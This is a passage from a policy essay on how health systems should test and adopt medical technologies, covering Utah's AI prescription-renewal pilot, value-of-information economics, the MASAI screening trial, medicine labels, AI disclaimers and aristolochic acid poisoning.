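Utah has gone further and let an AI tool refill prescriptions, a decision that normally belongs to a doctor. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend specific rules to let a company test a product. The office signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, and the service started in January 2026. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

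A patient who wants a prescription renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It can renew about 190 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

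Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

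The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce has since added, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. Without a threshold set in advance, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

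The number of patients is also small for detecting rare mistakes. Suppose that one renewal in 500 is dangerously wrong, that each patient has one renewal and that reviewing doctors recognise every such error. The chance that the first 250 patients include none is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. Over all 1,250 patients in the first two phases it falls to 8%, so doctors would probably find the problem in the second phase. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires all of them to be checked. Doctors would then have reviewed about 350 patients before the third phase, and the chance of missing the problem would be 50%.

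Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its proposal relied on a study, co-written by company employees, of 500 urgent care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Planning urgent care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. The commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the thin evidence and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

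The results from the first five months, published in May 2026, are somewhat encouraging. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered it overly cautious in 31% of them, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Overall, doctors agreed with what the software did in about 85% of cases.

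The state's data sheet also gives a more flattering figure: in 97% of the cases where the software recommended renewal, either the first or a second doctor supported it. The second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. Having a second doctor check some of the approved renewals might have lowered it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. But doctors also disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides, reports that Doctronic's doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other.

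Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were approving every renewal, so this result reflects the safety of the doctors and the software together more than that of the software alone. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Those measures will need a comparison with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, because people who renew promptly through an online service might have taken their medicine anyway.

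Doctors' organisations wanted the state to stop or slow down. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, arguing that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

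The state's argument was sound for the first phase, but it does not support the next two, in which patients receive drugs before a doctor's review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. By then the state had begun an independent review and formed a working group with the board. It also removed one drug from the list. All this suggests that officials are paying attention to the evidence and are not rushing to withdraw the doctors.

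The agreement's end date is a further safeguard. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, and Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to 12 more. The state can cancel at any time for any reason. If nobody acts, the company loses its legal protection, so a lack of evidence does not lead to permanent use by default. The programme is growing, however. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it also included pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

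### Four stages of adoption

Utah's agreement starts with real prescriptions under a doctor's supervision and ends with spot checks. A fuller scheme would begin before the tool influences care and include a randomised comparison before wider use. Researchers already have reporting standards for most of these steps. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of how accurately a model predicts, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. These standards set out what researchers should disclose, but hospitals and regulators still have to decide which results are good enough to proceed to the next step.

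A hospital first runs the tool silently, hiding its output from the people treating the patients. This shows whether the hospital's data reach the tool correctly, how accurate the scores are on its own patients, and how many alerts staff would have to answer. The test has to run long enough to include many cases of the condition the tool is meant to detect. If 4% of a hospital's visits involve sepsis, for example, 2,500 visits would include about 100 cases. If the tool caught 60 of them, the plausible range for its true detection rate would be about 50% to 70%. For a condition found in one visit per 1,000, the hospital would need 100,000 visits to be as certain.

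Running a tool silently, with its output hidden from staff, can't show whether they would act on an alert or whether acting would help. It also raises an ethical problem. In the first Penda study, a patient died after AI Consult had raised red alerts that the clinician could not see. Hiding output is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm. A hospital should decide in advance how long to keep it hidden, and whether someone outside the clinical team should look at the most alarming results.

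In a supervised pilot, a few trained clinicians use the tool and a qualified person remains responsible for each decision. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report how often users followed the advice, what errors occurred, how easy the tool was to use and whether anyone modified it during the study. A pilot can reveal practical faults, such as AI Consult's recommendations of tests that Penda's clinics did not have. A pilot is usually too small to reveal rare harms, and without a comparison group it can't establish a benefit. Seeing a recommendation may also make supervisors more likely to agree with it. A simple check is to have some of them decide on the case before seeing the tool's answer.

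The next design is a randomised rollout, in which the hospital chooses by lot the order in which wards get the tool. Few hospitals can install a tool and train everyone on the same day, so some wards have to wait, and these serve as the comparison group. Every ward eventually gets the tool if the results are good, which makes this design easier to accept than one that withholds it permanently. The analysis has to allow for seasonal changes in illness and for the possibility that staff move between wards and take new habits with them.

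A rollout can show that a tool improves decisions, and sometimes health, but detecting an improvement in health takes many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need nearly 11,000 in each group. The later Penda trial had 9,691 in total. A trial that randomised clinicians, as Penda did, would need even more patients, because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. A single hospital may therefore have to join others or accept evidence about decisions instead of health.

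The next stage is wider use, with less supervision of each case. The larger number of cases can reveal rare harms if someone checks for them. Suppose a renewal service handles 10,000 prescriptions a month and 20 are dangerously wrong. If doctors review a random 5%, there is about a 36% chance that they will miss all 20. Reviewing 10% lowers that chance to about 12%. Targeting cases that seem risky would find more errors, but estimating the error rate still requires a random sample. Once every patient has the tool, nobody can measure its benefit directly, so a hospital that is still unsure should continue to withhold it from a randomly chosen group.

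### What makes a condition hold

The schemes in Switzerland, Germany, England and the United States differ most in who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does.

| Scheme | Deadline | Who had to supply evidence | Comparison | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss therapies, 1999–2005 | June 2005 | Government programme | None for patients' results in Switzerland | Cover ended |
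| Swiss therapies, 2012–2017 | End of 2017 | Evaluations under the ministry's plan | None that settled the question | Cover became permanent |
| German apps | One year, often two | Maker | Randomised trials for permanent listings | App leaves the list |
| NICE, fracture software | Two years | Makers | Staff without AI | NICE may withdraw its support |
| TEMPO | None in the July 2026 announcements | Maker | None in the announcements | Not stated in the announcements |
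| Utah and Doctronic | One year, with one extension | Doctronic, later joined by an outside reviewer | Doctors' judgement of the same cases | Waiver expires |

A deadline is necessary but achieves little by itself. Switzerland had one both times, but the cover ended only once, in 2005. A deadline also has to suit the question. Two years is enough to find out whether staff miss fewer fractures with software, but too short to reveal a cancer that takes a decade to appear. If the important outcome takes longer to appear, a health system can set an early date for interim results and a later one for the final decision.

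Someone also has to pay for the research and have a reason to finish it. German makers earn money during the trial and lose their place if they have nothing to submit. The producer of a common herb has no comparable incentive, and the WHO's strategy brought no new research money. The drawback of relying on makers is that they choose what to study and how to describe it. A health system can reduce that problem by requiring them to publish their study plans beforehand and share the data with outside researchers. Utah started its independent review only after the pilot had begun.

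Whether the research answers the question depends most on the comparison group. The Swiss programme spent years on evaluation without finding out how patients fared, and Dexcom could collect a great deal of data and still not find out. A comparison is much easier to arrange before everyone has the tool. Afterwards, doctors have adapted their work to it, patients expect it, and taking it away from half of them looks like a cut in service.

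The same attachment is why removal should be the default. If a treatment stays until someone decides to remove it, officials have to confront those who use it and those who earn a living from it, usually with inconclusive evidence. The Swiss ministry did so in 2005 and lost the vote four years later. If use ends on a fixed date unless someone approves an extension, supporters have to make the case for keeping it. This will sometimes remove a tool that works, particularly where the benefit is small or the study was poor, so the maker should be able to reapply with better evidence. A hospital can write the rule into its contract with a vendor. The licence would expire on a set date unless a named committee voted to renew it after comparing the results with a pass mark agreed before the tool was used on the first patient.

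## Weighing early use against waiting for evidence

A licence that expires unless a committee renews it limits how long a bad tool can stay in use. A hospital could avoid most of the risk of using a bad tool by keeping each new tool out of routine care until a study is finished, but if the tool works, patients go without it in the meantime. Health economists have a theory for making this choice, which they developed mainly for drugs and devices and which needs little change for software.

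*Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) considers two options besides approving or rejecting a treatment. "Approval with research" makes the treatment generally available while a study goes on, and "only in research" restricts it to people in a suitable study. Germany's provisional list of health apps is a form of approval with research. The WHO's written policy on traditional medicine is closer to only in research, since it treats untested remedies as subjects for research, but a government that admits a remedy and never studies it is giving it ordinary approval.

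### Expected benefit

The theory starts with a treatment's net health effect, which is the health it produces minus the health that other patients lose because the money is no longer available for their care. Claxton and colleagues calculate it as

net health effect = *h* − *c*/*k*

where *h* is the health gained, *c* is the extra cost and *k* is the amount of spending that would produce one unit of health elsewhere. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in full health. If *k* is £20,000, a treatment that adds 0.3 QALYs and costs £4,000 more than usual care has a net effect of 0.1 QALYs.

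Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so economists average over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. The average can be positive even for a treatment that will probably turn out worse than the alternative. Claxton and colleagues found this with enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a non-invasive treatment for chronic angina, or chest pain from heart disease. EECP had only a 43% chance of being better value than standard care, but its expected net effect was slightly positive because its possible gains were larger than its possible losses.

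### The value of information

Suppose a health service is considering an AI tool that checks prescriptions. There is a 60% chance that it works and prevents 4 serious errors per 1,000 patients, and a 40% chance that it makes care worse and causes 3, perhaps because staff stop checking for themselves. Leaving money aside, the tool is expected to prevent 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 errors per 1,000 patients, which seems a good reason to adopt it.

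If the health service knew in advance whether the tool worked, it would use it only in that case, and would prevent an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 errors per 1,000 patients. The difference of 1.2 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In general,

EVPI = E[max NB(*d*)] − max E[NB(*d*)]

where NB(*d*) is the net benefit of decision *d*, "max" picks the best decision and E averages over everything uncertain. In the first term, the health service learns the truth and then decides. In the second, it has to decide first.

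EVPI is an upper limit on what research is worth, because no real study removes all doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures what a particular study is worth, based on what people would believe after seeing its results rather than on perfect knowledge. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of giving the right result for the prescription tool, whether the tool reduces errors or adds them. A health service that followed the result would prevent an average of 0.6 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3 = 2.04 errors per 1,000 patients. The study is therefore worth 2.04 − 1.2 = 0.84 prevented errors per 1,000 patients, or 70% of the value of perfect information.

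*Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* calculates the total value of a study by multiplying the EVSI per person by the number of patients each year and the number of years. Subtracting the study's cost gives what *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the expected net benefit of sampling. If this is negative, the study is not worth running.

### Early use, waiting and withdrawal

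Now suppose that the health service sees a million patients a year, that the tool will last ten years, and that a one-year study would settle whether it works. The health service has three options:

- **Use without a study.** The tool prevents an expected 1,200 errors a year, or 12,000 over ten years.
- **Waiting.** Nobody benefits in the first year. There is then a 60% chance of preventing 4,000 errors a year for nine years, which gives an expected 21,600.
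- **Use during the study.** The first year adds 1,200 to the 21,600, for a total of 22,800, provided that the health service always withdraws a tool that fails.

The proviso about withdrawal matters a great deal. A failed tool that stayed in use for the other nine years would cause 27,000 errors. Since there is a 40% chance that the tool fails, the expected damage from never withdrawing it is 10,800 errors. If the health service withdraws a failed tool only with probability *r*, use during the study prevents

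22,800 − 10,800(1 − *r*)

errors. This exceeds the 21,600 from waiting only if *r* is greater than 8/9, or about 89%. A health service that removes four out of five failed tools would do better to wait. If it never removes them, the study adds nothing, and the total falls back to 12,000.

The case for early use therefore depends on how reliably officials act on unfavorable evidence. Germany's app list might meet the 8/9 standard, because officials remove apps that lack adequate evidence, but Switzerland removed insurance cover for some therapies and later restored it.

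### Short product lives

Ten years is a long time for a piece of software, many of which go through several versions in that period. If the tool lasts *T* years, use without a study prevents 1,200*T* errors and waiting prevents 2,400(*T* − 1). Early use gains 1,200 in the study year. A failure to withdraw costs an expected 1,200 errors (40% of 3,000) in each of the remaining *T* − 1 years. Early use beats waiting when

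1,200 > 1,200(*T* − 1)(1 − *r*)

which means that *r* must exceed 1 − 1/(*T* − 1).

| Product life | Use without study | Waiting | Use during study, with certain withdrawal | Value added by the study | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 3 years | 3,600 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1/2 |
| 5 years | 6,000 | 9,600 | 10,800 | 4,800 | 3/4 |
| 10 years | 12,000 | 21,600 | 22,800 | 10,800 | 8/9 |

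A short product life lowers the value of research because fewer patients can benefit after the results arrive, while the study costs the same. It also makes waiting less attractive, since a one-year wait takes up a tenth of a ten-year product's life but half of a two-year product's. If the study takes *S* years, waiting prevents more errors than unstudied use only if the product's life, *T*, is more than twice *S*.

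The low thresholds for short-lived products rest on the assumption that the harm ends when the product goes out of use. If each version repeats the faults of the last, a health service could make the same errors for ten years with five successive two-year products. The relevant period is then how long the service uses that line of tools.

Claxton and colleagues found that a short useful life had the same effect for clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. When they assumed that a new drug would make clopidogrel obsolete after five years, research on clopidogrel was likely to be worth the cost only if the results came quickly.

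### Costs that cannot be recovered

The prescription example leaves out several things that matter in practice. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, reduce the full decision to seven questions, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. Is the treatment good value on current evidence?
2. Would approval commit large costs that nobody can recover?
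3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could researchers still do it after approval?
5. Will time settle other doubts, such as future prices or rival products?
6. Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Do the benefits of approval exceed what patients lose by it?

A yes to the first question is necessary for approval but not enough, partly because a health service that drops the prescription tool can't get back what it spent on connecting the software to patient records and training staff. Suppose those resources would have prevented *F* errors elsewhere. An early adopter loses the chance to prevent those errors whatever the study finds. A health service that waits loses it only if the tool works, so waiting prevents an average of 0.4*F* more errors elsewhere. Early use prevents 1,200 errors in the study year, so it is worse than waiting if *F* is more than 3,000, even if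 the health service is certain to withdraw a failed tool.

McKenna, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions*, apply the checklist to clopidogrel and to enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a treatment for chronic angina. EECP needs special machines, which make up 19% of its total cost. Each patient's treatment also has a high initial cost, which the health benefits took 14 years to offset in the 2011 analysis. Patients with chronic angina can often start treatment later. Using EECP only in research (OIR) was therefore better than approving it while research continued (AWR), provided the results came within nine years, even if AWR would have allowed the same research. With results after three years, the advantage was about 3,600 QALYs.

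Doctors give clopidogrel to patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, who cannot wait for a trial to finish. Restricting the drug to use only in research (OIR) was better than approving it only if the research reported within three years. Approval was better than waiting for a four-year study that was certain to finish, or for a one-year study with a 50% chance of finishing. Sepsis alerts are similar, because a patient who goes without a useful alert today gains nothing from proof next year that it works.

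Changing clinical guidelines and moving patients to another treatment also take time and effort. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* notes that OIR may be the only option when adoption is this hard to reverse. Claxton and colleagues point out that OIR or rejection can be right even for a free treatment if there is enough doubt about whether it works or does harm, and a vendor's offer of a free trial does not reduce that doubt.

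### Studies that early use prevents

The example also assumes that researchers can learn as much about the tool after everyone starts using it as they could before. But once a treatment is approved, doctors may think it unethical to withhold it from a control group, and its maker has little reason to pay for a trial. If early use makes the study impossible, early use prevents only 12,000 errors, compared with 21,600 from waiting. If the study still succeeds with probability *q*, early use prevents 12,000 + 10,800*qr* errors, which exceeds the total from waiting only if *qr* is more than 8/9. If the two probabilities are equal, each has to be above 94%.

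Waiting has a similar weakness, because a study can fail to recruit patients or lose its funding while the tool is out of use. If the tool is never used when the study fails, waiting prevents more errors than unstudied use only when the study has more than a 5 in 9 chance of finishing. A health service that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore be able to name who is collecting it.

Deciding whether to withdraw a tool is harder when its study never produces results than when the results are bad. Claxton and colleagues doubt that a health service can credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment because nobody did the research. The evidence is the same as on the day of approval, so patients could fairly ask why a treatment that was good enough last year no longer is. The prescription example supports their view, because removing the tool after a year without results would mean losing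 the expected prevention of 1,200 errors a year.

A rule that removes the tool anyway can still be worthwhile if it makes companies more likely to finish their studies. Suppose a share *a* of studies would finish without the rule and a share *b* with it, and tools that fail are always removed. In the ten-year example, the rule does more good than harm if *b* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. If 40% of studies would finish anyway, the rule has to raise that to more than 70%. It also has to be automatic, because officials deciding case by case would have good reason to let the tool stay. Claxton and colleagues suggest contracts with enforceable penalties, and think approval with research (AWR) may not be feasible without such contracts when the manufacturer is responsible for the research.

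### Who gains and who is harmed

Adding up errors treats a harm to one patient as cancelled by a benefit to another. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients speak a language that the tool handles badly. If the tool prevents 5 errors among the other 900 patients and causes 1 among these 100, it prevents a net 4 errors, the same as the successful tool in the example. But the smaller group suffers extra errors at a rate of 10 per 1,000 patients. A study that reported only the average would support using the tool for everyone, even though restricting it to the larger group would prevent 5 errors instead of 4.

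Early use also exposes today's patients to risks for the benefit of later ones. If the tool is harmful, it causes 3,000 errors in the study year, and many of the people affected will gain nothing from its withdrawal. Waiting also harms patients if the tool works, because using it would have prevented 4,000 errors that year. Claxton and colleagues argue that giving weight to future patients is consistent with how NICE already makes decisions, because NICE doesn't favour patients who can be identified over those who can't. They add that people with chronic conditions may be both current and future patients.

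That is a reasonable basis for counting future patients, but it doesn't settle how much risk to impose on people who never chose to take it. OIR has the advantage that patients who decline to join a trial still get standard care, so the trial gives them an additional option. But access may depend on living near a participating hospital.

### AI inside a screening trial

OIR can include many patients. If half of the million patients in the study year got the tool and the other half served as controls, it would prevent an expected 600 errors that year, half as many as if everyone got it. The expected ten-year total would be 22,200, as long as use continued after the trial only if the tool worked. Giving the tool to everyone during the study would prevent more errors over the ten years only if *r* was above 17/18, or about 94%.

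The Swedish mammography trial MASAI was of this kind. It took place within the public screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to standard reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read mammograms that the software gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

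The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the absence of a fall in detection was reassuring. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A serious loss of accuracy would probably have shown up by this point, while half of the women were still getting standard reading.

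In a later analysis, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The final results, released in January 2026, showed 82 interval cancers (cancers that screening had missed) in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial met its non-inferiority test, but chance could explain the difference in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues also report 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the control group, but they did not test this difference statistically.

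Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. How much the gain matters depends on whether the extra cancers would have made women ill. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, suggests that finding them is a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But harmless, slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and not to spread, so a clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence. The case for adoption is still good, because screening with AI is no worse and needs 44% less reading, which frees radiologists for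 other work.

MASAI's final results came nearly five years after the first participant joined. With the odds in the prescription example, waiting that long would be better than unstudied use only if the product lasted almost ten years. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* already compares it with version 2.1. Because of the interim analysis and the large AI group, patients lost much less during the long trial than they would have from simply waiting.

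By the time Lund University announced the trial's final results, many Swedish regions had started to use AI in breast screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that starting was fairly easy, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. A region can therefore stop with little loss at first, but stopping could become harder. If it trains fewer breast radiologists because AI has left them less to read, it can't quickly go back to two readers per mammogram when a later version performs worse. Continuing to give a random sample of women standard double reading would preserve some of that capacity and provide a comparison for the new version.

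## Warnings, reports of harm and withdrawal

In the ten-year prescription example, using a tool during a study was better than waiting only if the health service withdrew at least eight in nine of the tools that failed. Before anyone can withdraw a product, somebody has to suffer harm and connect it with the product, and a report has to reach people who can compare it with other reports and have the power to act. Until then, users often have only a warning to protect them.

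### Labels on remedies

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the label and leaflet of a registered herbal remedy to carry the statement about long-standing use and to tell people to consult a doctor or other qualified practitioner if they notice a side effect that the leaflet does not mention. That instruction also helps detect unexpected reactions, because it brings them to someone who can report them. The makers have the same duties to monitor side effects as other drug companies.

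The statement is accurate but mild. Many shoppers will take "long-standing use" as a recommendation, and the packet does not have to carry a warning that nobody has tested whether the product works. In the preamble to its law, the European Union (2004) acknowledged that even a long tradition does not rule out concerns about safety. Regulators may therefore ask for more data, but the EU did not put this caution on the label.

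In China, makers of factory-produced traditional medicines could write "unclear" on the label under adverse reactions, contraindications or precautions. *不良反应不明的中成药，正在消失* (刘, 2026), an article in the Economic Observer newspaper, cites a 2017 study of 1,618 labels, of which 81.7% had "unclear" under adverse reactions and 57.9% under contraindications. A rule that took effect in July 2023 gave makers three years to supply the missing information. Since 1 July 2026, the drug regulator has refused to renew the registration of products that still have "unclear" under any of the three headings.

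Products with old labels could stay on sale after the deadline. Registrations last five years, so a product renewed in July 2025 can keep its old label until July 2030. *中成药说明书禁标不良反应尚不明确 新规倒逼行业升级* (2026), on the news site 中华网, reports that shortly before the deadline, pharmacies in Zhengzhou were selling several brands of isatis root granules, a common cold remedy, with adverse reactions still listed as "unclear", and could lawfully continue afterwards. They also sold two brands of dandelion granules, one listing specific reactions and the other "unclear", which suggests that some makers had chosen not to find out what reactions their products cause.

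Even so, the rule has changed labels. By July 2026 the 20 best-selling products all had complete entries, though nobody has counted the rest. Caixin's *New Safety Rules Unlikely to Trigger Mass Delistings of Chinese Traditional Medicines* (2026) reports that applications to amend registered products, mostly their labels, rose from 2,655 in 2023 to 3,276 in 2025. Experts expect 20% to 30% of China's roughly 57,000 approvals to lapse within three to five years, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *中成药说明书禁标不良反应、注意事项“尚不明确”，有何影响？* (2026). Many of those will be for products that aren't being sold. One industry adviser told 刘 of a company with nearly 2,000 approvals that sold only 60 or 70 of the products.

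Makers can complete a label without a clinical trial, using reports of side effects, published papers and any studies done since the product went on sale. A revised label therefore lists harms that somebody has already noticed, such as diarrhoea and allergic reactions for the popular Liuwei Dihuang pills, and would miss a cancer that takes ten years to appear. The rule also does not cover effectiveness. Xie Yanming, a physician whose team has revised more than 100 labels, told 刘 that ineffective medicines disappear from the market because they can't get insurance cover. That is hard to believe, because insurance in Europe has long covered homeopathy.

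### Whether labels change behaviour

The closest American equivalent to the EU's sentence is a notice on dietary supplements saying that the FDA has not evaluated the maker's claim. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on this notice and gave their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. A general notice that appears on every product gives shoppers no reason to choose one over another.

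A specific warning with heavy news coverage can have a large effect. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, studied 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, adolescents' use of the drugs was about 31% below the level predicted from the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers treated as a sign of suicide attempts, were about 22% above the predicted level. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. If the researchers were right, the warnings frightened some patients away from treatment they needed.

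The WHO Global Traditional Medicine Centre (2026) is helping to develop a global trustmark for traditional medicine and wellness products, because it believes the market is growing faster than public safeguards. The mark would reassure people rather than warn them, and its value will depend on the evidence required to earn it. If it certifies only that a herb is pure, many buyers will still take it to mean that the herb works.

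### Disclaimers and disclosure for AI

Chatbots give medical disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, included one in 26.3% of its answers. The rate averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never gave a disclaimer.

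Disclaimers were also scarce on subjects where a mistake could do serious damage. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may help users more than a statement that the model is an AI. They also reached the models through a programming interface, so they could not have recorded fixed notices in consumer apps. Their results for medical images are inconsistent. They report an average disclaimer rate of 1.05% for 2025, but rates of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year. The four models' published rates average about 10%. Despite these weaknesses, the decline in disclaimers for written questions is clear.

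Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer is a better idea than putting one in every answer. A disclaimer under every answer would probably have as little effect as the notice on supplements, whereas a warning that appears only when someone asks about mixing two dangerous drugs gives them useful information.

Companies now put much of the warning in their terms and product descriptions, where users who don't read those pages will miss it. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Three months later the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and said it was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

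Clinicians may use AI without telling their patients, though some American states have begun to require disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required clinical messages to patients written by generative AI to include a notice of that fact and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. Patients learn from these disclosures that software was involved, but not whether anyone has tested it. The EU's herbal label is more informative on this point because it gives the basis for the maker's claim.

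### Aristolochic acid

In 1992 two women came to hospitals in Brussels with severe kidney inflammation, and their kidneys soon failed. Both had taken slimming pills for more than a year, according to *Assessment of the Role of Renal Organic Anion Transporters in Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*. Doctors found more patients who had attended the same weight-loss clinic. The pills contained the plant *Aristolochia fangchi*, known in Chinese as guang fang ji, instead of the intended *Stephania tetrandra*, or han fang ji. Aristolochia plants contain aristolochic acid, which scars the kidneys and causes cancer.

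Belgium took stephania off the market by the end of 1992, too late for women who had already taken the pills. By 1998, doctors there had identified more than 100 cases of the kidney disease, and 70% of the patients reached end-stage kidney failure, according to *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy* (Jadot, Declèves and colleagues, 2017). Nearly half developed cancer of the upper urinary tract. As a precaution, surgeons began offering to remove patients' own kidneys and ureters if they were on dialysis or had a transplant.

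The Brussels doctors found the cause quickly because the patients were young women who had attended the same clinic, taken high doses and developed an unusual pattern of kidney damage. Finding the cause took decades in the Balkans, where people consumed smaller doses. In the late 1950s, doctors recognised a kidney disease in farming villages near tributaries of the Danube, and researchers suspected moulds, heavy metals and viruses. In 1969 one researcher suggested that aristolochia seeds were getting into the wheat. The idea attracted little attention until 1993, when others noticed that the villagers' kidneys looked like those of the Brussels patients.

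By then people had used aristolochia as medicine for about 2,500 years. *Aristolochia Herbs and Iatrogenic Disease* (Tomlinson, Fernandes and Grollman, 2020) describes Portland's Powders, which became a fashionable treatment for gout in Britain in the 1750s. Patients were to take the powders daily for a year, in decreasing doses, and then every other day for a second year. Historians estimate that the full course contained about 365 mg of aristolochic acid. The Belgian women who reached end-stage kidney failure had taken an average of about 390 mg.

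Some doctors noticed that people who took the powders were dying. William Cadogan wrote that he had observed between fifty and sixty people whose gout seemed cured, all of whom died within six years. William Cullen knew of nine or ten people who completed the two-year course. All of them developed swelling from retained fluid and died within about three years. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that heart or liver disease could also cause such swelling, and that nobody can make a certain diagnosis from these accounts. But the doses and the timing fit kidney poisoning. Gout attacks stopped during treatment and the deaths came after it had ended, so patients had good reason to recommend the powders to friends.

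Researchers described the toxic effect of aristolochia on human kidneys in 1964, and in the 1980s others found that aristolochic acid caused tumours in rats and mice, as *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents* recounts. The Brussels pills contained the plant despite these warnings.

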